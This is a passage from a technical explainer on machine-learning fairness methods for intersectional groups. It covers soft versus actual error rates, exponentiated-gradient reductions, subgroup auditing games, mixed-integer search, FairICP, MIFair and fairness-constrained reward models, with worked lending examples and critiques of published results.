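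| | First group | Second group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft rate | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Rate with a steeper curve | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Actual true positive rate | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The soft gap can also be positive when the lender's decisions don't differ between groups. If everyone in one group scores 0.6 and everyone in another scores 0.9, the soft gap is 0.3 even though the lender approves them all.

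The middle row of the table comes from a curve that Mondal, Ansari and Das (2025) use in *APFEx*, a method for training on intersectional groups. It replaces each probability p with

tanh(5(p − 0.5)) / 2 + 0.5

which pushes probabilities towards 0 or 1 and so resembles a decision more closely. They also propose a straight slope between 0 and 1 around the threshold, partly because the tanh curve has almost no gradient for people far from it.

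The slope has a similar drawback. If it runs from 0.3 to 0.7, the measured gap in the example is 0.25, but only the first group's probabilities lie on the sloping part, so training can close the gap only by making that group worse off. If the slope runs from 0.45 to 0.55, the measured gap is exactly right, but the gradient is zero for everyone, which was the original problem.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, compare the groups' whole distributions of predictions instead of their averages. Their measure of the distance between two distributions f and h is

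D(f, h) = −log [ (∫ f h)² / (∫ f² × ∫ h²) ]

which is zero only if the distributions are the same. With their kernel estimate and a kernel width of 0.2, the two groups in the table are at a distance of about 3.3, so a penalty on D would detect the difference that the soft rates hide. (Adversarial training has a similar aim, but uses a second model that predicts the group.) On four tabular datasets and one of images, the method improved demographic parity and equal opportunity while keeping accuracy competitive.

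For equalised odds, the lender would apply this measure separately to repayers and defaulters. This is stricter than equalised odds, since matching distributions give equal rates at every threshold, including those the lender will never use. The experiments use attributes with two values, although the method extends to more.

### Small cells and small batches

Each training step usually estimates the gradient from a random batch of, say, 256 applicants rather than the whole dataset. If the repayers in some cell make up 0.2% of the data, the chance that a batch contains none of them is 0.998²⁵⁶, or 60%. Another 31% of batches contain exactly one, whose predicted probability must represent all the cell's repayers. Even if all 60 combinations of cell and outcome were equally common, more than half of the batches would be missing at least one of them.

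The noise also biases a penalty on absolute differences. Suppose two cells have the same soft rate, each has four repayers in the batch, and the predicted probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.3. The average absolute difference between their batch rates is then about 0.17, even though the true difference is zero. Training can reduce this false gap by making the predictions more alike, and the gap disappears if everyone gets the same prediction. Learned multipliers with signed differences largely avoid this bias, because chance differences in opposite directions cancel over many batches.

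There are several ways to deal with missing cells, and all have side effects:

| Remedy | Side effect |
|---|---|
| Use batches of 2,300, which miss the 0.2% group only 1% of the time | Training needs more memory and makes fewer updates per pass through the data |
| Draw equal numbers from every cell and outcome | The model sees the same few people repeatedly and may memorise them |
| Keep a running average of each cell's rate | The average includes predictions from earlier versions of the model |
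| Ignore a constraint when its cell is missing | Rare cells influence fewer updates |

Drawing equal numbers also changes the repayment rate in the training data, so the model will learn the wrong probabilities unless the lender corrects the weights in the prediction loss. Running averages seem the least harmful choice for a lender that can't use large batches, provided the model changes slowly. None of these remedies adds information about a small cell, such as one with only 20 repayers in the whole dataset.

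### Turning the constraints into weights

Agarwal and colleagues avoid soft rates by leaving the optimisation to an ordinary learning algorithm. The method works with any algorithm that can give some people's errors more weight than others'. Each round has three steps:

1. Use the current multipliers to calculate a label and a weight for every applicant in the training data.
2. Train an ordinary classifier on these labels and weights.
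3. Measure the classifier's actual error rates in every cell, and raise the multipliers on the constraints it violates.

The first step works because fixed multipliers turn the total loss into a sum over applicants, as in Yang, Huang and Chang's rule. For an applicant in cell g with outcome y, the cost of approving minus the cost of refusing is proportional to

e + λ(g, y) / P(g, y) − Λ(y) / P(y)

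Here e is −1 for a repayer and 1 for a defaulter. P(g, y) is the share of all applicants who are in g and have outcome y, and P(y) is the share with outcome y. The multiplier λ(g, y) is positive if the cell's rate is too high and negative if it is too low, and Λ(y) is the sum of these multipliers over all cells. The applicant's label is "approve" if the result is negative and "refuse" otherwise. The weight is the absolute value of the result.

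Suppose half of all applicants repay, and one cell's repayers make up 1% of all applicants. Suppose also that the only nonzero multiplier is on that cell's true positive rate, and that its value is either −0.02 or 0.02.

| Applicant | No constraint | Cell's rate too low | Cell's rate too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayer in the cell | Approve, 1 | Approve, 2.96 | Refuse, 0.96 |
| Repayer elsewhere | Approve, 1 | Approve, 0.96 | Approve, 1.04 |
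| Defaulter | Refuse, 1 | Refuse, 1 | Refuse, 1 |

In the last column, the lender trains the model to refuse people it knows repaid, which is a form of levelling down. The formula also divides by cell size, so the same multiplier has ten times the effect on each person in a cell a tenth as large. In very small cells, a few people can strongly influence the classifier.

The third step uses the exponentiated gradient algorithm. Each constraint k has a running score θ, which rises by a step size times the violation, and the multipliers are

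λ_k = B × exp(θ_k) / (1 + Σ exp(θ_j))

so their total never exceeds a limit B. Agarwal and colleagues describe this as a game between one player who chooses the classifier and another who chooses the multipliers. The algorithm stops when neither could gain more than a small amount by changing its choice. For each new applicant, the lender then picks one of the trained classifiers at random. It needs the sensitive attributes during training but not afterwards, unlike a lender that sets a different threshold for each cell.

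The method is guaranteed to find the most accurate fair mixture on the training data, up to a small error. The guarantee assumes that the learning algorithm finds the best weighted classifier in every round, so it is consistent with the hardness theorem. Real algorithms such as logistic regression minimise a substitute loss and may not find that classifier. In experiments on various datasets, the method compared favourably with three earlier ones.

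For lenders that object to random decisions, *FIFA* (2022) describes a second version of the method that tries a grid of multipliers and keeps the best single classifier. A grid is practical only with few constraints, so it is impractical for 30 cells.

### Soft rates for the model, actual rates for the multipliers

Cotter and colleagues point out that updating the model requires a gradient through the error rates, while updating a multiplier requires only the size of the violation. Their method therefore uses soft constraints to adjust the model and actual error rates to adjust the multipliers.

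This can correct the failure in the table of soft and actual rates. The soft gap there is zero but the actual gap is 0.5, so the multiplier on the first group's rate keeps rising until the actual rates are within the tolerance, pushing that group's soft rate below the second group's. A method that used soft rates for both purposes would have stopped at the start. The formal guarantee requires the soft violation to be at least as large as the actual one. Average probabilities don't meet this condition, as the table shows, but hinge-shaped functions can.

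Because the model and the multipliers now respond to different quantities, standard results about such games no longer apply, and finding a conventional equilibrium may be computationally hard. Cotter and colleagues prove that a weaker kind of equilibrium is enough, and that an algorithm can find it efficiently if it can minimise the model's loss at each step, which is again an assumption for neural networks. They also prove that the resulting mixture needs at most m + 1 models for m constraints. The lender with 116 inequalities could still have to maintain as many as 117 neural networks, but no more than that, however many rounds the training took.

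A classifier that satisfies the constraints on the training data can still violate them on new applicants. Woodworth and colleagues show that the gap on new people can grow with the complexity of the set of models the lender chooses from, so they hold back part of the data for a later correction. With two groups, the best correction of a classifier with a gap of α achieves exact equality and adds at most α to the error rate. With this correction, the amount of data needed to control the gap no longer depends on how complex the models are.

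### More than two outcomes

A lender might want to predict whether an applicant will repay on time, repay late or default. Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026), in *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness in Binary and Multi-class Classification Tasks*, extend Agarwal and colleagues' method to such cases. Equalised odds then requires

P(Ŷ = k | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = k | Y = y)

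for every group a, every true outcome y and every prediction k. With three outcomes and 30 cells, that makes 174 independent equalities instead of 58. Each applicant now gets a separate weight for every possible prediction, and the prediction with the highest weight becomes the training label.

They prove that after T rounds the result is within about

B × √(log(n + 1)) / √T

of the best possible, plus any error made by the learning algorithm, where n is the number of constraints. The logarithm is good news for intersectional groups. In the two-outcome case, going from 2 groups to 30 cells raises the number of inequalities from 8 to 120, but only about doubles the number of rounds needed for the same precision, if B stays the same. Training time is therefore less of an obstacle than the shortage of data in small cells.

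The experiments used seven datasets with more than two outcomes and three with two. On the seven, at least one version of the method beat ordinary logistic regression on both fairness and predictive performance in 90.5% of comparisons. The version that enforced equalised odds did best overall. In 18 of 21 comparisons, no other version or baseline beat it on both measures. On the two-outcome datasets, the trade-off between fairness and predictive performance was clearer, and no method beat ordinary logistic regression on both measures. An older method that resamples the training data did better when the underlying classifier was a random forest.

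The measure of equalised odds in these experiments averages the signed differences in true and false positive rates. Differences in opposite directions cancel, so the score can be zero even when equalised odds is violated. Each dataset also had only one sensitive attribute (in one of them, the type of wine), so the experiments provide no direct evidence about cells.

### APFEx

Mondal and colleagues do train on cells. The fairness loss in APFEx is the mean difference over all pairs:

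fairness loss = average of |M_i − M_j| over all pairs of cells i and j

where M is a cell's soft rate of positive predictions or its soft true positive rate. Since the loss leaves out false positive rates, the method can enforce demographic parity or equal opportunity but not equalised odds.

APFEx's main novelty is how it combines the gradients of the prediction loss and the fairness loss. If some direction improves both, it moves in that direction. It gives more weight to a loss that is improving more slowly, and tries random weights when progress stalls. Mondal and colleagues prove that this process approaches a point where no small change improves every loss at once, provided the losses are smooth and a further technical condition holds.

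A classifier that gives everyone the same prediction can be such a point, and this seems to have happened in four of their five experiments. The table shows their results for training on cells:

| Dataset | Accuracy without constraints | Accuracy with APFEx, three versions | Gap in true positive rates with APFEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 83.3% | 76.0%, 76.0%, 76.1% | 0 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 65.1% | 45.8%, 45.8%, 54.2% | 0 |
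| German credit | 77.2% | 68.5%, 68.5%, 68.5% | 0 |
| Heart disease | 82.2% | 42.4%, 42.4%, 57.6% | 0 |
| CelebA (smiling) | 85.9% | 84.5%, 85.2%, 84.9% | 0.011, 0.012, 0.006 |

The zero gaps that Mondal and colleagues interpret as the complete elimination of bias probably come from classifiers that give everyone the same prediction. Such a classifier has no gaps because its true and false positive rates are the same in every group, as they would be for a lender that refuses all applicants. The gaps are zero in all ten repetitions, which is very unlikely for a classifier that distinguishes between people. On COMPAS and the heart data, the two accuracies also add up to exactly 100%, as they would if one version predicted "yes" for everyone and the other predicted "no". About 76% of people in the Adult data have low incomes, so predicting a low income for everybody would also give the reported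 accuracy.

CelebA, a set of 202,599 photographs of celebrities, is the exception. The task was to predict who is smiling, with gender and hair colour as the sensitive attributes. Without constraints, the gap in true positive rates was about 0.20. The version of APFEx that used both fairness losses reduced the gap to 0.006 and lost one percentage point of accuracy. A rival method that treats the two attributes separately had a gap of 0.007 and an accuracy of 84.2%, so on this evidence the advantage of training on cells is small.

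### Reward models for language models

The same fairness constraints have also been used in training language models. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, which scores responses and learns from people's choices between pairs of them. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) adds the constraints to the reward model so that it doesn't serve some groups' preferences worse than others'.

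If r is the score, w the response that a person preferred and l the one they rejected, the model's predicted probability of that choice is

p = σ(r(w) − r(l))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The training problem is

minimise over the model, and maximise over λ ≥ 0: −average of log p + Σ λ_k × violation_k

The violations are anchored differences between groups' average values of p. For equalised odds with K groups there are 4(K − 1) constraints, as for the lender. The algorithm alternates between training the reward model with fixed multipliers and raising the multipliers on violated constraints. It restarts the model from random parameters in every round and averages the parameters from all the rounds at the end.

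Choi and colleagues give a bound on the remaining violation, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

ρ + (a term of order R/√T) + (a term of order √(log(1/δ) / n_min))

The first term is the error in training the model in each round. The second shrinks as the number of rounds, T, increases and grows with the largest multiplier allowed, R. The third depends on the size of the smallest group, n_min, although for equalised odds it should depend on the size of the smallest combination of group and outcome.

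The guarantee is limited because its proof relies on two assumptions that don't always hold. The first is that the violations are convex in the model's parameters, which is false for neural networks. Averaging the parameters of separately trained networks can produce a bad network. Cotter and colleagues return a mixture of models because they don't assume convexity. The second assumption is that soft violations are never smaller than actual ones. In the example with probabilities of 0.6, 1.0 and 0.2, the soft gap is zero but the actual gap is 0.5.

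A more basic problem is how Choi and colleagues define the outcome. In equalised odds, Y is a fact about the world, such as whether an applicant repays. They set Y to 1 if the reward model itself ranks the preferred response higher, and to 0 otherwise. Their constraint therefore compares the model's average confidence across groups, separately for the choices it predicts correctly and those it gets wrong, but does not limit how often the model is wrong.

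Suppose the reward model agrees with 90% of one group's choices and 60% of another's. In both groups, the average probability is 0.8 when the model agrees and 0.3 when it disagrees. The constraint holds exactly, although the model is wrong four times as often about the second group. Their version of demographic parity is closer to requiring equal accuracy. It compares the average probability over all choices, so it would show a gap of 0.15. Defining Y by the model's ranking also violates Agarwal and colleagues' requirement that the groups being compared not depend on the classifier's predictions.

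Choi and colleagues first tested the method on census data about employment. The equalised-odds version reduced the gap from 0.112 ± 0.132 to 0.073 ± 0.037. This reduction is small compared with the uncertainty, so it is only weak evidence that the method works. Accuracy was 88.4%, compared with 87.7% without constraints. The demographic-parity version did better on its own measure, reducing the gap from 0.037 ± 0.026 to 0.007 ± 0.005.

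They then used three small language models from 2024 to train reward models on PRISM, a dataset of people's preferences between responses that includes demographic information. One test was BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social groups. In its ambiguous questions, the text doesn't contain the answer, so the model should choose "unknown". The bias score measures how far the answers follow stereotypes instead, and zero means no bias.

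| Model | No constraint | Demographic parity | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.73 | 6.81 | 12.96 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.91 | 9.15 | 10.86 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.44 | 9.11 | 10.87 |

Both constraints reduced bias in every model, but demographic parity reduced it more each time. In a test of toxic language, where the reward model chose among ten responses, the equalised-odds version gave the least toxic results for Gemma and Phi-3, while demographic parity did slightly better for Qwen. Neither test has error bars. Because of how Choi and colleagues define Y, the comparison also doesn't show which of the two standard criteria works better for reward models.

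The paper presents the method as suitable for intersectional groups such as married Asian women. Its appendix explains how to form a group for every combination of attributes and counts the resulting constraints. But the experiments include no error rates for these individual groups, so they don't test whether the method reduces the gaps between them.

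## What can be done when there are too many groups to list?

The training methods described so far keep a separate rate or multiplier for every group. This is easy with the lender's 30 cells or 71 groups, but some subgroup classes are far too large. Twenty binary attributes produce about 3.5 billion groups if a group's definition can leave some attributes unspecified, and linear rules over continuous attributes define infinitely many. In these cases, a developer can search for the worst-treated group without checking each one in turn, or measure how strongly the predictions depend on all the attributes together.

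### Subgroup fairness

Kearns and colleagues search for groups that violate their criterion instead of listing every group. The criterion, false positive subgroup fairness, requires the size-weighted violation of every group g in the class to be at most γ. As before, the size-weighted violation is the share of all applicants who belong to g and default, times the difference between g's false positive rate and the overall rate.

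An auditor here is a program that searches for a group on which a finished classifier breaks this limit. It needs only each applicant's sensitive attributes, true outcome and decision, so a credit scoring company could allow an audit without revealing its model or its other data.

The search works by giving each defaulter a score. Suppose 500 of the lender's 1,000 applicants default and it approves 50 of them, which is a false positive rate of 10%. Each approved defaulter scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and each refused defaulter scores −0.1. A group with 12 approved defaulters and 28 refused ones then has a total of

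12 × 0.9 − 28 × 0.1 = 8

Dividing by the 1,000 applicants gives 0.008, which is the group's weighted violation (0.04 × 0.2). The auditor searches for the rule over sensitive attributes that gives the highest total. It then repeats the search with the signs reversed to find groups whose defaulters the lender approves unusually rarely.

### Why auditing is a learning problem

A rule that separates approved defaulters from refused ones is a classifier, so the auditor faces an ordinary machine learning problem. Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing a subgroup class is equivalent to weak agnostic learning of that class, which means finding a rule that predicts a yes-or-no label slightly better than chance, if the class contains such a rule. The learning is "agnostic" because it doesn't assume that any rule in the class fits the labels well.

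The connection is simplest when the lender approves half of all defaulters. If someone guesses that the lender approves the defaulters in g and refuses the rest, then

accuracy of the guess = 1/2 + 2 × (g's share of defaulters) × (FPR of g − FPR of everyone)

For the lender that approves all Black men and all white women and nobody else, guessing decisions from sex alone or race alone is right half the time, because neither has any effect on its own. Guessing that it approves only Black men is wrong only for white women, so it is right 75% of the time. The formula gives the same accuracy, 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 × 1/2, because Black men are a quarter of the defaulters and their false positive rate is 0.5 above average.

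### What the hardness theorem implies

Kearns and colleagues proved that auditing is hard in the worst case, using earlier proofs that weak agnostic learning is hard even for very simple rules. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can audit certain populations in polynomial time. This holds for groups defined by combinations of yes-or-no attributes, by linear rules, or by polynomial rules of limited degree. The result shows that even checking a finished classifier can be hard when there are many groups, whereas Woodworth and colleagues' theorem was about training a fair classifier for two groups.

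The theorem rules out an auditor that is always fast and always right, but a particular set of loan records may still be easy to audit. The equivalence holds separately for each population, so if a standard method such as logistic regression or boosting can solve the learning problem on the lender's data, it can also do the audit.

The theorem also matters little when there are few attributes. If a group's definition can leave attributes open, each applicant belongs to only 2^p − 1 groups, where p is the number of attributes, however many values each attribute has. With 12 attributes, that is 4,095 groups per person, so a computer can count the members of every non-empty group among 10,000 applicants with about 41 million additions, which takes seconds. With 30 attributes, each applicant belongs to about a billion groups, and direct counting becomes impractical.

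A search that isn't exhaustive can prove that a classifier is unfair, but not that it is fair. If the auditor finds a group that breaks the limit, anyone can check that group's rates. If it finds none, the classifier may be fair or the search may have missed a group.

### A game between a learner and an auditor

To train a fair classifier, Kearns and colleagues set up a game between two algorithms, a learner and an auditor. Each round of the simplest version has three steps:

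1. The learner trains the classifier with the lowest total of errors and penalties, using the average of the penalties from earlier rounds.
2. The auditor searches for the group with the largest violation, judged by the average of the classifiers from earlier rounds.
3. If that violation exceeds γ, the auditor puts a penalty of size C on the group. Otherwise it adds no penalty in that round.

The algorithm outputs a random mixture of all the classifiers. Agarwal and colleagues' method can be seen as a version of the same game that keeps a multiplier for every group in every round, whereas this algorithm stores only the groups that the auditor has found.

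The penalties change the learner's loss for approving each defaulter. Suppose C is 10 and, in one round out of ten, the auditor has picked a group containing 5% of the defaulters because its false positive rate was too high. The average penalty is then 1. Approving a defaulter in the group adds a loss of 1.95 instead of 1, and approving one outside it adds 0.95. If the group's rate had been too low, the losses would be 0.05 and 1.05. Doubling the penalty in that case would make the loss inside the group −0.9, so approving known defaulters there would reduce the learner's total loss.

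The game is at equilibrium when neither algorithm can do better by changing its choice. If neither could gain more than ν, the mixture's error rate is within 2ν of the best possible, and no group's violation exceeds

γ + (1 + 2ν) / C

Kearns and colleagues give two ways to approach this point. In the version with a polynomial guarantee, the learner adds random noise to the accumulated costs before it chooses each classifier, a technique called follow the perturbed leader. The number of rounds is

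T = 4√n × log(2/δ) / ν⁴

where n is the number of people and δ is the chance of failure. For 2,000 people and ν = δ = 0.05, that is about 100 million rounds, and the learner has to train many classifiers in each of them. Even then the violation could exceed γ by 0.055. The guarantee matters mainly because it shows that fair learning is no harder, in principle, than the two learning problems inside it.

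The three steps above describe the practical version, called fictitious play. The learner and the auditor each solve one learning problem per round and add no noise. Mathematicians have proved that this process eventually reaches equilibrium, but not that it does so in a polynomial number of rounds. The guarantees for both versions, like Agarwal and colleagues' guarantee, assume that the learning problems are solved perfectly.

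### The Communities and Crime experiment

Kearns and colleagues tested fictitious play on records of 1,994 US communities from the 1990s. The task was to predict which communities were in the top 30% for violent crime, using 122 features. They treated 18 of these as sensitive, including the percentages of several racial groups, the average income of each group and the racial make-up of the police. Each record describes a whole community rather than a person, and a subgroup is any set of communities that a linear rule over the 18 attributes can pick out. There could be around 10⁴⁴ such sets.

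Both the learner and the auditor used linear regression as a quick substitute for perfect learning. The results fluctuated widely at first, but most runs had settled by 6,000 to 8,000 rounds. Predicting low crime everywhere gives an error rate of about 30%. The fairest classifiers had an error rate of about 21% and no violation that the auditor could find. The most accurate had an error rate of about 12% and a weighted violation of 0.025. A violation of that size could mean that low-crime communities in some group make up 10% of the data and have a false positive rate 25 percentage points above average.

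The experiment shows that the method can work on a real problem with infinitely many possible groups, but the theory guarantees little about the result. Kearns and colleagues set C to 10, so even a perfect equilibrium guarantees only that violations are below γ + 0.1, and 0.1 is large compared with the values of γ they tried, which ranged from 0 to 0.029. They also measured everything on the training data, treating the 1,994 communities as the whole population. By their formula, estimating violations to within 0.025 for every linear classifier and every linear group would take on the order of 142/0.025² communities, or more than 200,000.

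### From false positives to equalised odds

False positive subgroup fairness covers only half of equalised odds. The other half needs a matching limit for repayers:

P(g and repay) × |TPR of everyone − TPR of g| ≤ γ

Kearns and colleagues note that their techniques also work for this limit, but they don't test it. To enforce both limits, the auditor would run four searches per round instead of two, because each rate can be too high or too low. The learner's costs for repayers would also vary by group. The game remains solvable in principle, because approving everybody still satisfies every constraint.

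Even with both halves, the result would be weaker than equalised odds across cells, because weighting by size gives small groups little protection.

### Exact search with mixed-integer optimisation

Němeček and colleagues replace the approximate search with mixed-integer optimisation, a way of solving problems where some variables must be whole numbers, such as 0 or 1. The software splits the problem into smaller cases and discards any that can't contain the best answer. If it finishes, its answer is provably the best. Finishing can take exponential time, which is hard to avoid given the hardness theorem.

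One way to find the group with the largest fairness violation is to use a yes-or-no variable for each attribute value, such as "woman" or "over 60". The variable is 1 if the group's definition includes that value. Together, these variables determine who belongs to the group, and the software chooses them to make the violation as large as possible. Their number depends on the number of attribute values, not the number of people. For groups defined by linear rules, the problem needs one such variable per person and is much harder to solve.

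They tried this on samples of 50,000 people from each of five Californian census datasets. For groups defined by attribute values, the software found the most unfair group within ten minutes, and it also proved that no other was worse. For linear groups, it usually ran out of time before it could prove this, but the groups it found consistently had notably larger violations than those found by GerryFair, the software that Kearns and colleagues released. GerryFair could therefore pass a classifier that is demonstrably unfair.

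The results also show why Němeček and colleagues prefer named combinations to linear rules. In a dataset about travel times, the combination with the greatest unfairness was white women, while the linear rule was a weighted sum of 18 terms.

For training, the software starts with no fairness constraints. Each time it finds a promising classifier, it searches for a group that violates the limit. If it finds one, it adds a constraint for that group, discards the classifier and continues. Most groups never need a constraint of their own, because correcting a few of the worst violations brings the rest under the limit:

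| Dataset | Sensitive attributes | Possible groups | Average number of constraints added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4 | 1,229 | 3.8 |
| Travel time | 6 | 47,339 | 5.0 |
| Mobility | 11 | 11,567,699 | 0.8 |
| Employment | 11 | 18,381,599 | 22.5 |
| Public health coverage | 12 | 56,008,799 | 9.9 |

Němeček and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 10,000 people per dataset, allowing up to four hours for training and five minutes for each search. No run needed more than 47 constraints, even with linear groups. The classifiers were slightly less accurate than ones trained without constraints, though in some datasets the difference was negligible. They met the fairness limit almost exactly on the training data. On new data, the violation was sometimes larger, but mostly less than 1.5 times the limit.

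These experiments again use false positive subgroup fairness, which leaves true positive rates unconstrained. Constraints on those rates should be straightforward to add, because the limit for repayers is also linear. The limit used in the experiments, 0.01, was so loose that the mobility classifier met it without any constraints, and Němeček and colleagues had to lower it to 0.005 for that dataset.

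The number of possible groups also makes the achievement look larger than it is, because with 12 attributes, direct counting could find the worst group among 10,000 people in seconds. At this scale, adding constraints only when a group violates them is more useful than the exact search, and it works with direct counting too. Training the classifier is harder. Linear models and very short rules are manageable, but the software sometimes struggled to find a good classifier made of just three rules. Němeček and colleagues suggest combining their group search with gradient-based training, which would allow larger models but without a proof that the classifier is the best one.

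### Shuffled attributes

Lai and Guan developed *FairICP* (2025) from their earlier paper, *Flexible Fairness Learning via Inverse Conditional Permutation* (2024). Instead of searching for groups, the method uses the original definition of equalised odds, which requires that the sensitive attributes give no further information about the prediction once the true outcome is known. If this holds, the lender could swap the sensitive attributes of two people who both repaid, and the data would look just as plausible.

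FairICP makes a shuffled copy of the attributes and trains a second model, the discriminator, to distinguish real records from shuffled ones. Each record contains a prediction, an outcome and a set of attributes. The shuffling doesn't use the predictions, so in a large sample the shuffled attributes satisfy equalised odds whatever the classifier predicts. If the discriminator can distinguish the real records, the classifier must be violating equalised odds. The shuffling keeps each person's attributes together, such as Black, female and over 60, so it never creates a new combination. This lets the discriminator detect unfairness to combinations of attributes.

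If D is the probability that the discriminator assigns to a record being real, its loss is

L_d = −(average of log D over real records) − (average of log(1 − D) over shuffled records)

and the classifier minimises

(1 − μ) × prediction loss − μ × L_d

The number μ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between accuracy and fairness. The minus sign rewards the classifier when the discriminator does badly. A discriminator that can only guess has a loss of log 4, or about 1.39. In each round, the algorithm draws a new shuffle, improves the discriminator and then adjusts the classifier. The algorithm needs the sensitive attributes during training.

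Shuffling the attributes correctly is difficult. A completely random shuffle would also break the link between attributes and outcomes, so the discriminator could recognise the real records even if the classifier were fair. Fair dummies, an earlier method by Romano, Bates and Candès (2020), estimates how the attributes are distributed for each outcome and draws artificial attributes from that distribution. This distribution is very hard to estimate when there are many attributes and some are continuous.

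Lai and Guan use Bayes' rule to turn the problem round:

P(attributes | outcome) = P(outcome | attributes) × P(attributes) / P(outcome)

Every shuffle contains the same attributes and the same outcomes, paired differently. When the probabilities for everyone are multiplied together, the factors that depend only on the attributes or only on the outcomes are therefore the same for every shuffle and cancel. This leaves only the probability of the outcome given the attributes, which ordinary regression can estimate.

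Suppose one applicant repaid and belongs to a cell where 90% repay, while another defaulted and belongs to a cell where 60% repay. The probability of their outcomes is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 with their own attributes and 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 with each other's. The algorithm therefore swaps their attributes with probability 0.06 / (0.36 + 0.06), or one in seven. If both had repaid, the two products would be equal and the probability of a swap would be one half.

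The gain depends on the outcome being simpler to model than the attributes. With ten binary attributes and no further assumptions, there are 1,024 repayment rates to estimate, about as many as the probabilities in the distribution of the attributes. Regression helps because it assumes some structure, for instance that each attribute has a separate effect.

A lender with a yes-or-no outcome can use an even simpler method: shuffling attributes at random among the repayers and, separately, among the defaulters. This gives valid copies without estimating any probabilities. Lai and Guan's technique is most useful for outcomes with many values, such as the amount repaid, where hardly any two people have exactly the same outcome.

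Shuffling can also test a finished classifier. In the earlier example with 50 repayers in each of 30 cells, the lender might find a gap of 0.23 in the true positive rate. It could shuffle the repayers' attributes 999 times and calculate the gap each time. If hundreds of shuffles produce a gap at least as large, chance could explain the gap the lender found. If only nine do, the p-value is (1 + 9) / (1 + 999), or 1%.

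### How well FairICP works

Lai and Guan first checked the shuffles on 200 artificial observations for which they knew the correct probabilities, with between 1 and 10 attributes that affected the outcome and up to 100 that didn't. As the number of attributes grew, modelling the outcome gave much better shuffles than modelling the attributes. They then trained models on 500 observations with up to about ten attributes. FairICP did almost as well as a version that used the true probabilities, and its advantage over fair dummies increased with the number of attributes.

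They also used four real datasets, each split at random 100 times into training and test data. The crime data cover the same 1,994 communities, but the task is to predict the crime rate itself, and the sensitive attributes are the percentages of Black, Hispanic and Asian residents. The ACS Income data cover 100,000 people, with sex, race and exact age as attributes. Adult and COMPAS use sex and race, each with two values.

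The first number in each pair below is the prediction error (mean squared error for crime and the share of wrong predictions elsewhere). The second measures how much the predictions depend on the attributes once the outcome is known. It is 0 under equalised odds and at most 1.

| Dataset | No constraint | FairICP | Fair dummies | HGR | GerryFair | Reductions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime, one race | 0.340, 0.130 | 0.386, 0.016 | 0.402, 0.023 | 0.386, 0.026 | – | – |
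| Crime, three races | 0.340, 0.259 | 0.418, 0.054 | 0.621, 0.058 | 0.596, 0.068 | – | – |
| ACS Income | 0.210, 0.073 | 0.215, 0.025 | – | 0.220, 0.021 | 0.262, 0.050 | – |
| Adult | 0.155, 0.042 | 0.159, 0.010 | 0.161, 0.011 | 0.165, 0.006 | 0.187, 0.031 | 0.161, 0.005 |
| COMPAS | 0.336, 0.046 | 0.402, 0.008 | 0.417, 0.008 | 0.443, 0.008 | 0.438, 0.020 | 0.400, 0.002 |

HGR is a 2019 method that penalises a general measure of correlation, and "Reductions" is Agarwal and colleagues' method. Lai and Guan chose the settings to make the methods about equally fair, so the errors are roughly comparable.

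FairICP's clearest success is on the crime data with three races, where its error is about 30% lower than either competing method's. With one race, it is no more accurate than HGR, though somewhat fairer. The comparison favours FairICP to some extent, because HGR has no standard version for several attributes and Lai and Guan averaged its penalty over them. GerryFair equalises only one of the two error rates and wasn't designed for this measure of fairness.

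Considerable unfairness also remains on some datasets. On ACS Income, a statistical test still detected a violation in 80% of the splits. On COMPAS, a measure based on differences in error rates fell from 0.858 to 0.471, still far from equality.

FairICP's contribution is to handle several attributes at once when the outcome or some of the attributes are continuous. Lai and Guan present it as filling a gap, since most research on equalised odds considers a single attribute, but Agarwal and colleagues' 2018 method could already handle several categorical attributes by treating every cell as a group. In the table, that method does about as well as FairICP on Adult and COMPAS, and it could also have handled ACS Income if Lai and Guan had divided age into bands. A lender whose attributes are sex, race and three age bands therefore has little need for FairICP.

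### Equalised odds as a single number

The 58 equalities for the lender's cells can also be written as one equation. Equalised odds holds exactly when the conditional mutual information between the prediction and the attributes, given the outcome, is zero:

I(Ŷ; A | Y) = Σ_y P(y) Σ_(a,ŷ) P(a, ŷ | y) × log [ P(a, ŷ | y) / (P(a | y) × P(ŷ | y)) ] = 0

The fraction compares how often a combination of attributes and prediction occurs with how often it would occur if the attributes and prediction were independent. For each outcome, the inner sum can't be negative, and it is zero only if these two frequencies are equal for every combination. FairICP's discriminator compares the same two distributions but measures the distance between them differently.

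*MIFair* builds a training penalty from this formula. It replaces P(y) with two positive weights that the developer chooses, and the total is still zero under the same conditions. The penalty has the same form for 2 groups or 2,000, and it also works with more than two possible predictions. The paper acknowledges that the idea has precedents. A 2012 method called Prejudice Remover used mutual information for demographic parity, and Cho, Hwang and Suh extended this approach to equalised odds in 2020.

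A single number is convenient, but the lender still has to estimate it from the same cells. If every cell has the same true positive rate, the mutual information among repayers should be zero. In a sample it averages about

(G − 1) / (2n)

for G cells and n repayers. With 30 cells of 50 repayers each, that is 29/3,000, or about 0.010. For comparison, consider the lender that approves 80% of repayers in the majority and 10% in a minority that makes up 1% of all repayers. Its true mutual information is 0.011. A severe injustice to a small group therefore produces almost the same number as pure chance does in a modest sample. It is also about the same as the number for two equally large groups with true positive rates of 85% and 73%.

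The problem is worse during training, because *MIFair* estimates the penalty by counting within each batch. According to the paper, batches must be large and include people from every group. *MIFair* avoids more elaborate estimators because they can be slow and unstable.

The penalty also has the same weakness as soft rates. Because it uses the average predicted probability in each cell, it can be zero while the actual true positive rates differ widely. FairICP's discriminator can detect such differences because it receives each person's prediction.

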